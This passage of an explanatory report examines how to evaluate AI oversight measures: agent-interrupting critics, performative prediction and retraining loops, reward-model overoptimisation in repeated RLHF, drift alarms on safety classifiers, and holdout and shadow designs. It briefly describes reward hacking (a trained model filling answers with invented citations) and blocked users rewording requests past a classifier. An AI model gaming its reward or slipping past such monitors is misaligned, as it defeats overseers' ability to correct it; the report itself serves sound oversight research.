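The shares for MiniMax are calculated from its loss of 26 points and the paper's ratio of 7.3 disruptions to each recovery. Fifty tasks are enough to detect a loss that large but not to establish a small gain, and the gains from interrupting agents have so far been small. If the true gain on ALFWorld is 2.8 points and the intervention changes the same share of results as in the pilot, a developer would need almost 1,700 tasks to detect it.

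Even the full ALFWorld test was too small to reliably detect the 2.8-point gain it measured. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that it could reliably detect changes of about 4 points, and they treat the gain as evidence only of the effect's direction. The p-value of 0.014 comes from a one-sided test. If it was not adjusted for testing four versions of the intervention, a Bonferroni correction would raise it to about 0.056.

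*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) describes a far smaller pilot of ten tasks, in which only one run failed after a warning.

A developer who needs to know d itself, perhaps to predict results at another failure rate, needs many successes. Estimating a rate near 56% to within 10 points takes about 95 successes. An agent that succeeds 11% of the time would need about 860 tasks to produce that many.

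### Chance, and other tasks

Agents also succeed and fail partly by luck, which inflates both r and d. Always choosing the better of two runs raised Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%. If both were ordinary runs, then the first failed and the second succeeded on about 11% of all tasks. By symmetry, the reverse happened on about another 11%. An intervention that did nothing would therefore have a recovery rate of 11/43, or 26%, and a disruption rate of 11/57, or 19%. Its break-even rate would be 43%, the same as Qwen's failure rate.

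That is harmless if the developer keeps to the same tasks, because the net change is zero. But applying those rates to a harder benchmark with an 80% failure rate would forecast a gain of 17 points from doing nothing. Vasudev and colleagues matched tasks and random seeds, which may have reduced this problem. A developer can check for it by running the agent twice without the intervention and counting how many results change.

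The true recovery and disruption rates may also differ between tasks. The paper reports a 25% recovery rate and a 15% disruption rate for GLM across HotPotQA and GAIA combined. GLM fails on 66% of GAIA tasks, so those rates imply a gain of 11 points there, yet all four versions of the intervention lowered its score. The underlying counts are also odd, because they imply that GLM failed in 72% of its runs without the critic, a higher failure rate than it had on either benchmark.

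Vasudev and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether a pilot on one kind of task predicts results on another, and that it probably doesn't. *AgentTether* (2026) gives a reason to agree. It compared two ways of repairing an agent's failed tasks, one with intervention during the run and one without. The method with intervention fixed ten more tasks than the other in banking, one more in retail, and the same number in airline bookings.

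The results also depend on the models. The critic was tiny, one agent had only 8 billion parameters, and none of the three is close to today's best. A stronger agent fails less often, which makes any given r and d less favourable, but it may also cope better with a mistaken warning. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents built on larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. The share corrected ranged from 33% to 66% across agents, so a critic that correctly spots an error may still interrupt an agent that is about to fix it.

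### Separating the trigger from the response

Comparing "critic on" with "critic off" tests the rule for when to intervene together with whatever the system does next. Even if the combination works, the developer may not know which part to improve. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) recommends comparing different triggers while keeping the response the same.

The main example is a monitor that warned agents about faults and gave them information to help them recover. Together, the warnings and information raised the share of tasks that agents completed. The researchers who built the monitor then moved the same number of warnings to other points in the runs, as a kind of placebo. This changed the completion rate by 0.88 points, with a 95% interval from −4.39 to 6.14, so they found no sign that the timing mattered. Changing the recovery information did matter. Building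 a more accurate detector might therefore not have been worth the effort, although the interval is consistent with a modest benefit from better timing.

Such controls are uncommon in the work that Zhang and Chang examined. Of the 94 comparisons and diagnostic results they selected, 33 compared agents' performance on whole tasks, and only 14 of those included the uncertainty of the difference.

A developer who can save an agent's state can run a more precise test by branching runs from the same point and comparing the results of different actions. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) does this. Among moments with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds were mixed together along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve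 the decisions. Training a controller on the branch results worked better, and a quarter of the intervention branches was enough to get 92% of the improvement.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Schools have used predictors of this kind for longer than AI developers have. Since 2012, Wisconsin has scored pupils on their chance of finishing high school on time and labelled them as low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) reports an AUC of 0.80 for the forecasts, based on about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The scores were too pessimistic overall but ranked pupils roughly correctly.

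No one had assigned the labels at random, so the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These pupils were nearly alike apart from the label, and a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is an estimate of the label's effect. Labelling a pupil high rather than moderate risk raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 11.6). Only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the cut-off to include, so the effect remained uncertain despite the huge dataset. The estimate is also weak evidence about pupils far from the cut-off.

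The label was only a recommendation to give a pupil priority. Schools could respond with tutoring or counselling, or do little, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that many lacked the guidance and money to do more. An earlier trial randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no detectable change in suspensions or low grades.

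Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the individual scores may have been unnecessary. Information about schools and districts could be enough to choose a group of pupils at least as suitable for help, provided the help works equally well for anyone not already very likely to graduate. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

### A randomised trial of a whole procedure

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided most of these difficulties by randomly assigning women to complete screening procedures with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 women. In one group, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the system marked suspicious areas for them. In the other group, two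 radiologists read every scan without AI. The comparison therefore includes the effects of how radiologists responded to the marks, including any overreliance on them.

The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 cases per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, which is a good reason to accept a procedure that is no worse than the old one.

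Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups. The percentage detected can rise when screening finds slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, which is one reason to give more weight to interval cancers.

Measuring an effect on a rare outcome takes a very large trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, gives interim results for the first 80,033 women in a trial of AI-supported cancer screening. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). If a classifier is meant to prevent one serious incident in 100,000 requests, its developer can't expect a small pilot to show whether it does.

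The trial doesn't show how much of the result came from the AI's accuracy, but a hospital doesn't need to know that to decide whether to adopt the procedure. A developer can copy the design by randomly assigning whole accounts or teams to a monitoring procedure that includes the human reviewers, and setting the largest acceptable loss before seeing the results.

### When better accuracy is worth buying

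Once a pilot has shown that an intervention helps, the developer may have money to improve it. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares spending it on better predictions with spending it on reaching more cases. The comparison uses the prediction-access ratio:

$$\text{PAR} = \frac{\text{gain from expanding access}}{\text{gain from improving prediction}}$$

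Expanding access is the better purchase if its cost, divided by the cost of improving prediction, is less than this ratio.

In Perdomo's simplest model, the benefit of intervening varies between cases along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. There is capacity for a share α of cases, and the predictor's forecasts have a correlation of γ with the true benefit. Choosing the cases with the highest predicted benefit gives an average gain of

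$$V = \alpha\mu + \gamma\,\sigma\,\varphi(z_\alpha)$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and z_α is the point with a share α of the curve above it. The first term is what the developer would get by choosing cases at random, and the second is what the predictor adds. When capacity is scarce and μ is small compared with σ, the ratio for equal small increases in α and γ is roughly γ/α.

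Suppose reviewers have time to help with 1% of agent runs, and the predictor's correlation with benefit is 0.2, so it explains only 4% of the variation. Doubling the reviewers' capacity to 2% would add about 16 times as much benefit as raising the correlation to 0.21. Even with a predictor this poor, the extra reviewers are better value unless they cost more than about 16 times as much as the better predictor. Improving the help itself, by raising μ, brings gains of the same order as improving the predictor. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses the same ratio for programmes that try to find the people in greatest need.

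These results apply to predictors of benefit, not to a critic trained to forecast failure. Perdomo also limits them to interventions that help most of the people who get them, such as vaccines and tutoring. When an intervention can do harm, a predictor is also useful for ruling out cases the intervention would hurt, and reaching more cases may make things worse.

For interventions that interrupt agents, the recovery and disruption rates give a better idea of how much accuracy would help. In the ALFWorld pilot, a perfect critic would have prevented all the disruptions and added 6.2 points to the gain. With the same critic, a response that recovered 24% of failures instead of 12% would have added 10.7 points. For MiniMax on HotPotQA, perfect prediction would have raised success by 30 points compared with the real critic, but switching the critic off would have raised it by 26.

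## Retraining on data the predictor has changed

A pilot tests an intervention with one fixed version of the predictor. Once the intervention is in everyday use, it changes the cases and outcomes that developers record, and they eventually retrain the predictor on those records. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) worked out when this cycle settles and what kind of predictor it produces.

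A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that forecasts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. A performative prediction can also make itself wrong. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert who all take the route their navigation system predicts will be fastest, and so block it. None of the drivers is trying to manipulate the system, which is why the survey treats performativity as more than another name for Goodhart's law.

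### Stable and optimal predictors

Let θ stand for a predictor's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when the developer uses the predictor θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the predictor's loss, or error, on case z, its performative risk is

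$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

The predictor affects this quantity both through its errors on each case and through the cases that arise. A performatively optimal predictor has the lowest performative risk. Retraining does something different, because it fits each new predictor to the data that the previous one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

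A predictor is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has changed returns the same predictor. Developers can check for stability by fitting a new predictor to current data and seeing whether it does better than the old one. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out that optimality is harder to confirm, because current data don't show what data another predictor would produce. Lucas made the same objection to forecasting the effects of a new policy from data collected under an old one.

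### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In terms of agents, suppose there are two kinds of run, with X = 1 for the riskier kind and X = −1 for the safer kind. The predictor gives each run a failure probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is

$$P(Y=1\mid X) = \tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$$

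Here μ is how much the kind of run affects the outcome by itself, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects it. A positive ε could mean that a forecast of failure triggers warnings that derail the agent. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. If every forecast is 50%, then θ is zero and 70% of the riskier runs fail. Ordinary learning from those runs gives θ = 0.20. Using that predictor raises their failure rate to 74%, so retraining gives θ = 0.24, and retraining again gives 0.248. Each round sets θ to μ + εθ, which settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33.

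| Predictor | θ | Forecast for riskier runs | Actual failure rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Retrained once | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Retrained twice | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The stable predictor is perfectly calibrated, while the optimal one exaggerates the risk by almost 7 percentage points. The optimal predictor still has the lower error because the exaggeration pushes riskier runs closer to certain failure and safer runs closer to certain success, making both easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which reduces error by fitting the existing data better, from steering, which reduces error by changing the data. Moving from the stable predictor to the optimal one raises the error on existing data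 by 0.0069, but the resulting change in the data then lowers the error by 0.0111.

Steering can reduce a predictor's error while making outcomes worse. If 80 of every 100 runs are of the riskier kind, 62 of the 100 fail when every forecast is 50%, 65 fail with the stable predictor, and 66 fail with the optimal predictor, which is the most accurate of the three.

Accuracy can also conflict with a good intervention. Suppose ε is −0.2, so a forecast of failure leads to effective help. The optimal θ is then 0.14, lower than the stable value of 0.17. The optimal predictor understates the risk, so the help prevents slightly fewer failures among the riskier runs, which keeps their outcomes easier to predict.

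### When retraining settles down

In the coin example, retraining quickly approaches the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it will always converge to a single stable predictor if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the predictor changes. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The smoothness, β, limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss. The strong convexity, γ, sets a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

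The condition works because it ensures that retraining brings any two predictors closer together. If they are a distance m apart, using one instead of the other moves the data by at most εm, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεm. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεm/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the predictors by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, retraining converges to the same predictor wherever it starts.

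For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, and the distance from the stable point falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and then to 0.002. With a factor of 0.9, removing 99% of the initial distance could take 44 rounds, or nearly four years of monthly retraining.

If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome jumps when the forecast crosses a threshold, as it can when a decision rule triggers an intervention. Suppose a system interrupts every run whose forecast probability of failure is at least 50%, and every run succeeds if interrupted and fails if left alone. If the forecast is 100% for every run, the system interrupts them all and none fail. Retraining on those data gives a forecast of 0%, so the system stops interrupting, every run fails, and the next forecast is 100% again.

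No stable predictor exists in this example. The forecast with the lowest error is 50%, which always triggers an interruption and is always off by 50 percentage points. The problem may be milder when scores vary widely, because a small change in the predictor then moves only a few cases across the threshold.

The basic theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining gets close to the stable point with high probability. Their proof requires the sensitivity to be below half the previous limit and uses a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of features. Developers can deploy updates less often and collect more data between them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that this works better when feedback is strong.

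### When the stable predictor is a bad one

Convergence to a stable predictor is reassuring only if that predictor performs well. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal predictors are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the data. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this bound can be too wide to rule out any predictor. In their example, the only stable point has the highest performative risk of any predictor.

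In one version of their example, θ lies between −1 and 1, using the predictor always produces the outcome z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so it approaches zero. The performative risk, −0.25θ², is highest at zero.

Suppose a developer starts with θ = 0.8, which has a loss of −0.16. On the resulting data, θ = 0.6 would have a loss of −0.18, so the developer switches to it. The data then change, and the actual loss rises to −0.09. In the next round, the loss is again expected to fall but rises instead. The loss equals half the squared forecasting error minus half the squared outcome, so both accurate forecasts and large outcomes lower it. Retraining improves the forecasts but doesn't account for their effect on the outcomes.

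Retraining converges here as long as εβ/γ is below 1, but the stable point is the worst one whenever εβ/γ is above ½. Miller and colleagues prove that below ½, and under a further condition on how the data respond, the performative risk is convex. A developer can then look for the optimum by deploying slightly different predictors and comparing the results. It is often faster to estimate how the data respond to the predictor and then choose the best predictor under that estimate. Either way, the developer has to vary the predictor deliberately, since retraining to convergence won't find the optimum.

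A performative forecast, one that changes the outcome it predicts, can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed this in 1954. On a graph of outcomes against forecasts, both between 0 and 1, an unbroken line from one side to the other must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. Economists had earlier doubted that such forecasts could be accurate, and Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts would change behaviour and so invalidate themselves.

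In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate forecasts are always achievable if outcomes lie in a limited range, even when outcomes jump as the forecast crosses a threshold. The method makes one forecast at a time and uses its past errors to keep later forecasts calibrated, overall and within many groups. The final predictor picks at random from the rules used along the way. The result applies to forecasts that change outcomes but not features, so it doesn't cover users who reword their requests.

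Such forecasts can still be useless. In Perdomo's example, the predictor has no features to use, and the true probability is one percentage point above any forecast of 50% or lower and one point below any higher forecast. A predictor that chooses at random between 50% and very slightly more is calibrated, but its mean squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. Always forecasting 0% or always forecasting 100% gives an error of 0.01.

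If the outcome is failure, a forecast of 0% leads to failures in 1% of cases and a forecast of 100% leads to failures in 99%. The two forecasts are equally accurate, so accuracy gives the developer no reason to prefer the first. As with the harmful self-fulfilling predictions about radiotherapy, the developer has to compare the outcomes directly. Perdomo notes that the loss can include the outcome the developer wants, but minimising that loss still requires knowing how forecasts change outcomes.

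### Outside changes and stable signals

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the predictor, such as a new product or a new hacking tool. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data in round t as a mixture:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

A share α of the data comes from an outside distribution P, which the predictor doesn't affect. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the current stable point by at most (1 − α)εβ/γ. Without outside data, a factor εβ/γ of 1.5 would be too high to guarantee convergence, but if half the data come from outside, the factor falls to 0.75.

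Outside data therefore weaken the feedback, but the stable point moves whenever those data change. If that point moves by at most 1 unit per round, the theory guarantees that a predictor with a factor of 0.75 will eventually stay within 4 units of it. With a factor of 0.2, the limit is 1.25 units. Retraining on recent data works well when the outside world changes slowly but can do badly when it changes abruptly.

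Strong feedback doesn't necessarily erase everything that the predictor didn't cause. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome for a case is s + bf, where f is the forecast, b is the strength of the feedback and s is a part that doesn't depend on the predictor. Hardt's example is a video platform that displays videos more prominently if it expects people to watch them for longer. Here s reflects the quality of the video. With a penalty δ on large forecasts, retraining gives

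$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1+\delta}$$

which converges to s/(1 + δ − b) if b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Suppose s is 2 minutes and b is 1.5. Without a penalty, forecasts that start at zero go to 2, 5 and 9.5 minutes and keep growing. With δ = 1, they settle at 4 minutes. Developers usually add such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it stops the feedback from running away.

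If b is the same for all videos, the forecasts end up proportional to s, so they rank the videos by quality. But they are badly calibrated, because people watch the example video for 8 minutes, twice the forecast. A rule with a fixed threshold would have to account for this.

The ranking can also fail if feedback is stronger for some cases than for others. A better video with an s of 3 minutes and a b of 0.5 would get a forecast of 2 minutes and rank below the first. A stable signal can also be undesirable. If raters consistently prefer long answers for no good reason, retraining will preserve that preference because it doesn't depend on the predictor.

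Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from two rounds of retraining. In the coin example, θ rose by 0.04 and then by 0.008, and the ratio of the second change to the first is 0.2, which equals ε. A developer could use this ratio to calculate the stable value of 0.25 without retraining again. The method works only if nothing else in the environment changes. If μ had risen from 0.20 to 0.21 before the last round, the second change would have been 0.018, and the estimate of ε would have been 0.45.

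### Repeated RLHF

Developers who repeat RLHF create a similar cycle. A reward model shapes the trained model, and ratings of that model's new answers are used to train the next reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether repeating RLHF removes the overoptimisation that a single round can produce.

The researchers trained a version of the language model Pythia with 410 million parameters. The small reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. A large reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human raters and supplied the trusted score. In each of four rounds, the current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new small reward model on these choices and used PPO to train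 the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds and tested the results on 2,000 new instructions.

| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best |
| Reward model | Latest only, or several combined by their scores or weights | Little difference at the smaller size |
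| Starting point for the trained model | The original model, the latest one, or a blend | The original was most reliable |

Repeated rounds helped a great deal. In the first round, the trusted score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the models that restarted from the original kept a positive trusted score even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whichever options the researchers chose. In every round, the small reward model's scores matched the trusted scores less closely as the trained model moved far from its starting point.

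Training on only the latest preferences improved on the first round with the same number of comparisons, so fresh data helped by themselves. Pooling the data from all rounds also gave the reward model four times as many comparisons by the fourth round. A sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's data, did only slightly better than the latest data alone, so the quantity of data seems to have mattered more than the mixture of old and new.

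A bad round could do lasting damage. When each round started from the latest trained model, the model overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its answers had become less varied, so later training had a narrower range of answers to learn from. Starting from a blend of the latest model and its own starting point worked better on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Combining several reward models helped more at the larger size, and some combinations came close to the results from pooled data.

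Wolf and colleagues argue that the convergence condition generally fails in repeated RLHF, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the model trained against it. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 points higher. With a KL penalty of 0.01, the model that maximises the objective writes the higher-scoring answer more than 99.99% of the time. If retraining the reward model reverses that small lead, the model trained against it will almost always write the other answer. In this simple case, a heavier penalty would make the model's answers change more gradually. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, and a neural network's loss generally isn't strongly convex in its weights. None of this proves that the cycle will diverge, and it didn't in these four rounds.

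Wolf and colleagues also suggest that a performatively stable reward model would not be overoptimised, because it would still be the best fit for the answers it brings about. The earlier example of invented citations suggests this may be too optimistic. Eventually, 99.9% of the trained model's answers contained an invented citation, so only about two in 1,000 pairs of answers would compare one that has an invented citation with one that doesn't. A new reward model trained on these pairs would have little evidence that such citations are bad. Older data would contain many more useful pairs.

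The experiment's models are tiny by current standards, and no people rated the answers. Gao and colleagues found that the trained model's size didn't affect the shape of the overoptimisation curve, but that larger reward models overoptimised less. Raychev and colleagues' largest model peaked earlier. For both reasons, three rounds may not be the right number elsewhere.

### Finding out whether a loop exists

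A developer may not know whether predictions affect outcomes. If retraining returns the same predictor, there may be no feedback, or the cycle may have reached a stable point. Comparing flagged cases with unflagged ones doesn't show which is true either, because the two groups already differed before the predictor flagged any cases.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning the predictions at random. Before anyone trains a predictor, a coin toss labels each case as high or low risk, people or systems respond to the label as they normally would, and a standard statistical test compares the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome rates are p₀ and p₁, the estimated number of cases for each group at the 5% significance level is

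$$N = 3.84\,\frac{2(p_0+p_1)-(p_0+p_1)^2}{2(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

| Outcome rate after a low-risk label | Outcome rate after a high-risk label | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | about 190 |
| 50% | 52% | about 4,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 11,500 |

These numbers are too low for a reliable test. With groups of this size, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly twice as many cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl use "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. A developer whose test finds nothing should therefore report how large an effect the test could have missed.

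The simple version of the test also assumes that labels have the same effect on every kind of case. If a high-risk label causes ten extra failures among coding tasks and prevents ten among research tasks, the overall failure rates are equal and the test detects no influence. The test can also be dangerous, because a random label may trigger a real intervention or prevent one that someone needs.

A test with random labels measures the average effect across all cases, including many the real predictor would never flag, so even a clear result doesn't determine whether to use a particular decision rule. Interrupting an agent could help on the runs a critic would select and still do harm on average, or the reverse.

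Drift alarms are cheaper because they need neither random labels nor outcomes. They compare a predictor's recent scores with scores from an earlier period. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the shares of scores below any given value in the two samples:

$$D = \max_x \big|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\big|$$

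If 10% of the earlier scores and 40% of the recent ones are above 0.6, D is at least 0.3. Leong tested the alarm on four safety classifiers and five kinds of input change, in 800 test runs. The alarm correctly detected the change in 86.8% of runs, counting only those in which a matching stream without a change raised no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 requests on average. On more varied traffic, like a real product's, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless Leong reset the alarm's threshold using similar traffic.

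The changes in these tests were large, since most replaced harmless prompts with mainly harmful ones. Smaller changes take longer to detect. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of requests, and this share falls to 2% after the company starts blocking flagged requests. With 100 scores per sample, an ordinary test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 0.19, so it would probably miss this gap of 0.08. The developer would need nearly 600 scores per sample for it to reach significance.

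Leong emphasises that the benchmark measures how well changed scores are detected, not lost accuracy. A classifier can remain accurate while the mix of requests changes, or lose accuracy while its scores look the same. The alarm can also miss the kind of feedback in the coin example. If warnings derail agents but the critic scores each run before the first warning, more runs will fail but the scores will not change.

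An alarm also doesn't show whether an intervention helps. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and the classifier flags all 100. After blocking begins, it flags only 20. The other 80 senders may have given up, or they may have reworded their requests and got the answers they wanted. The score distributions would look almost the same in both cases, even though the system gives no harmful answers in the first and 80 in the second. To tell which happened, the developer has to examine the requests that got through, or compare the harm that followed with the harm in similar cases where the system didn't intervene.

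## Designing oversight that keeps yielding evidence

A pilot measures an intervention's effect once, and the effect may change afterwards. If a rule intervenes whenever a score is high, there are no similar cases without the intervention to compare against, so a developer who wants to keep learning about the effect has to plan for it before launch. The designs below have different drawbacks, but the test for each is whether the overseer can still find out if intervening helps after the predictor has been in use for a year and users and models have adapted to it.

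### Random holdouts

A permanent holdout is the most direct way to pass this test. The system scores every case as usual, but a random draw exempts a small share of the cases in which it would have intervened. Suppose a critic flags 50,000 agent runs in three months. The system interrupts 98% of them and lets a random 2%, or 1,000 runs, continue. If 62% of the held-out runs fail and 55% of the interrupted ones do, interrupting prevents about 7 failures per 100 flagged runs. The standard error of the difference is

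$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{1{,}000}+\frac{0.55\times0.45}{49{,}000}}\approx 0.016$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 10 points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, which means that the number of held-out runs matters much more than their share. A product with only 2,500 flagged runs would have 50 in its holdout and a standard error of 7 points, as large as the effect itself.

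The holdout in this example leads to about 70 extra failures, while the interruptions prevent about 3,430. If an intervention does harm, as it did for MiniMax, the held-out runs avoid that harm.

The developer can repeat the comparison every quarter. Suppose that a year later, after several updates to the agent, 58% of held-out runs and 57% of interrupted runs fail. The difference is now 1 point, with an interval from −2 to 4, so there is no longer good evidence that interrupting helps, even if the critic is as accurate as before.

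A holdout also provides better data for retraining, because it shows what happens when the system leaves flagged runs alone. Without it, the developer sees outcomes without intervention only for unflagged runs, a problem known as selective labels. Each held-out run represents 50 flagged runs, so it gets a weight of 50 when the developer retrains the predictor of baseline risk. A few unusual held-out runs can then have a large influence on the new predictor.

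Selecting the holdout separately for each request would help attackers. Someone who sends a normally blocked request 100 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one copy through a 2% holdout. Selecting whole accounts instead makes this much harder.

A holdout can't measure deterrence either. Suppose 80 of 100 scammers give up when they hear that the company has started blocking scams. The holdout shows how blocking affects the 20 who still try, but the other 80 give up whether or not their accounts are exempt. To measure deterrence, the company would have to compare whole markets, perhaps by introducing blocking in randomly chosen countries first.

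People may also ignore a predictor's advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly selected caseworkers received a tool for choosing employment programmes. The tool recommended the programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, but caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations. Such a trial measures the effect of providing the advice, which may be close to zero even if the advice is good.

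### When to withhold a safeguard

Medical researchers usually justify random assignment by real uncertainty about which treatment is better. The same reasoning often justifies randomizing whether to interrupt an agent, since an interruption can ruin a good run. It doesn't justify randomizing whether to block instructions for making a pathogen, because there is no real uncertainty that blocking them is better.

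In the most dangerous cases, a holdout would also produce little evidence. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 requests a year, and answering one in 1,000 of them would lead to serious harm. If the company answered 2% of them as a holdout, there would be an 82% chance that none of those 200 requests was dangerous, so it would probably learn almost nothing. It would also have an 18% chance of contributing to serious harm.

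It also matters whether the people who bear the risk can agree to it. A customer can agree to let some of their own agents run without interruptions, but nobody can ask the future victims of a scam before letting the scammer through. A company could limit a holdout to customers who have agreed to it, exclude requests above a certain level of danger, and decide in advance how much harm would end the experiment.

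Randomising only near the threshold is a milder option. If the usual rule interrupts runs that score above 0.6, the developer could use this one instead:

$$P(\text{interrupt}\mid \text{score } s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s<0.55\\ 0.5 & \text{if } 0.55\le s\le 0.65\\ 1 & \text{if } s>0.65\end{cases}$$

A run that scores 0.95 always gets the safeguard, and the coin toss affects only runs where the developer was nearly indifferent about using it. If 4,000 runs fall in the middle band and about half of them fail, the standard error is again about 1.6 points. The results show whether to move the threshold up or down. This method is similar to comparing Wisconsin pupils on either side of a cut-off, except that the coin toss makes the two groups comparable. Neither method gives much information about cases with much higher scores.

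### Shadow running

In shadow running, the system logs a predictor's scores but nobody acts on them. This requires only computing power and some delay before the safeguard starts. It also records baseline risk, because no intervention has changed the outcomes.

Suppose a critic monitors 1,000 agent runs in shadow mode and would have interrupted 300, of which 240 failed and 60 succeeded. Interrupting all 300 could have prevented at most 240 failures and caused at most 60. The log can't narrow that range, because no runs were interrupted. It can still show that a critic isn't worth testing, for example if nearly all the runs it flagged succeeded.

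Shadow running also helps compare a new classifier with the one already in use. Suppose the old classifier blocks 400 requests, and the new one, in shadow mode, would have blocked 300, with 250 in common. The company can see what followed from the 50 requests that only the new classifier flagged, because users got answers to them, but not what would have followed from the 150 that only the old one flagged. If the company wants to switch, it most needs to know about those 150, because the new classifier would let them through.

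Shadow running doesn't pass the test by itself, because nobody adapts to a rule that has no consequences. A company that relied on it alone would learn about adaptation only after launch, and would need a holdout then.

### A measure kept in reserve

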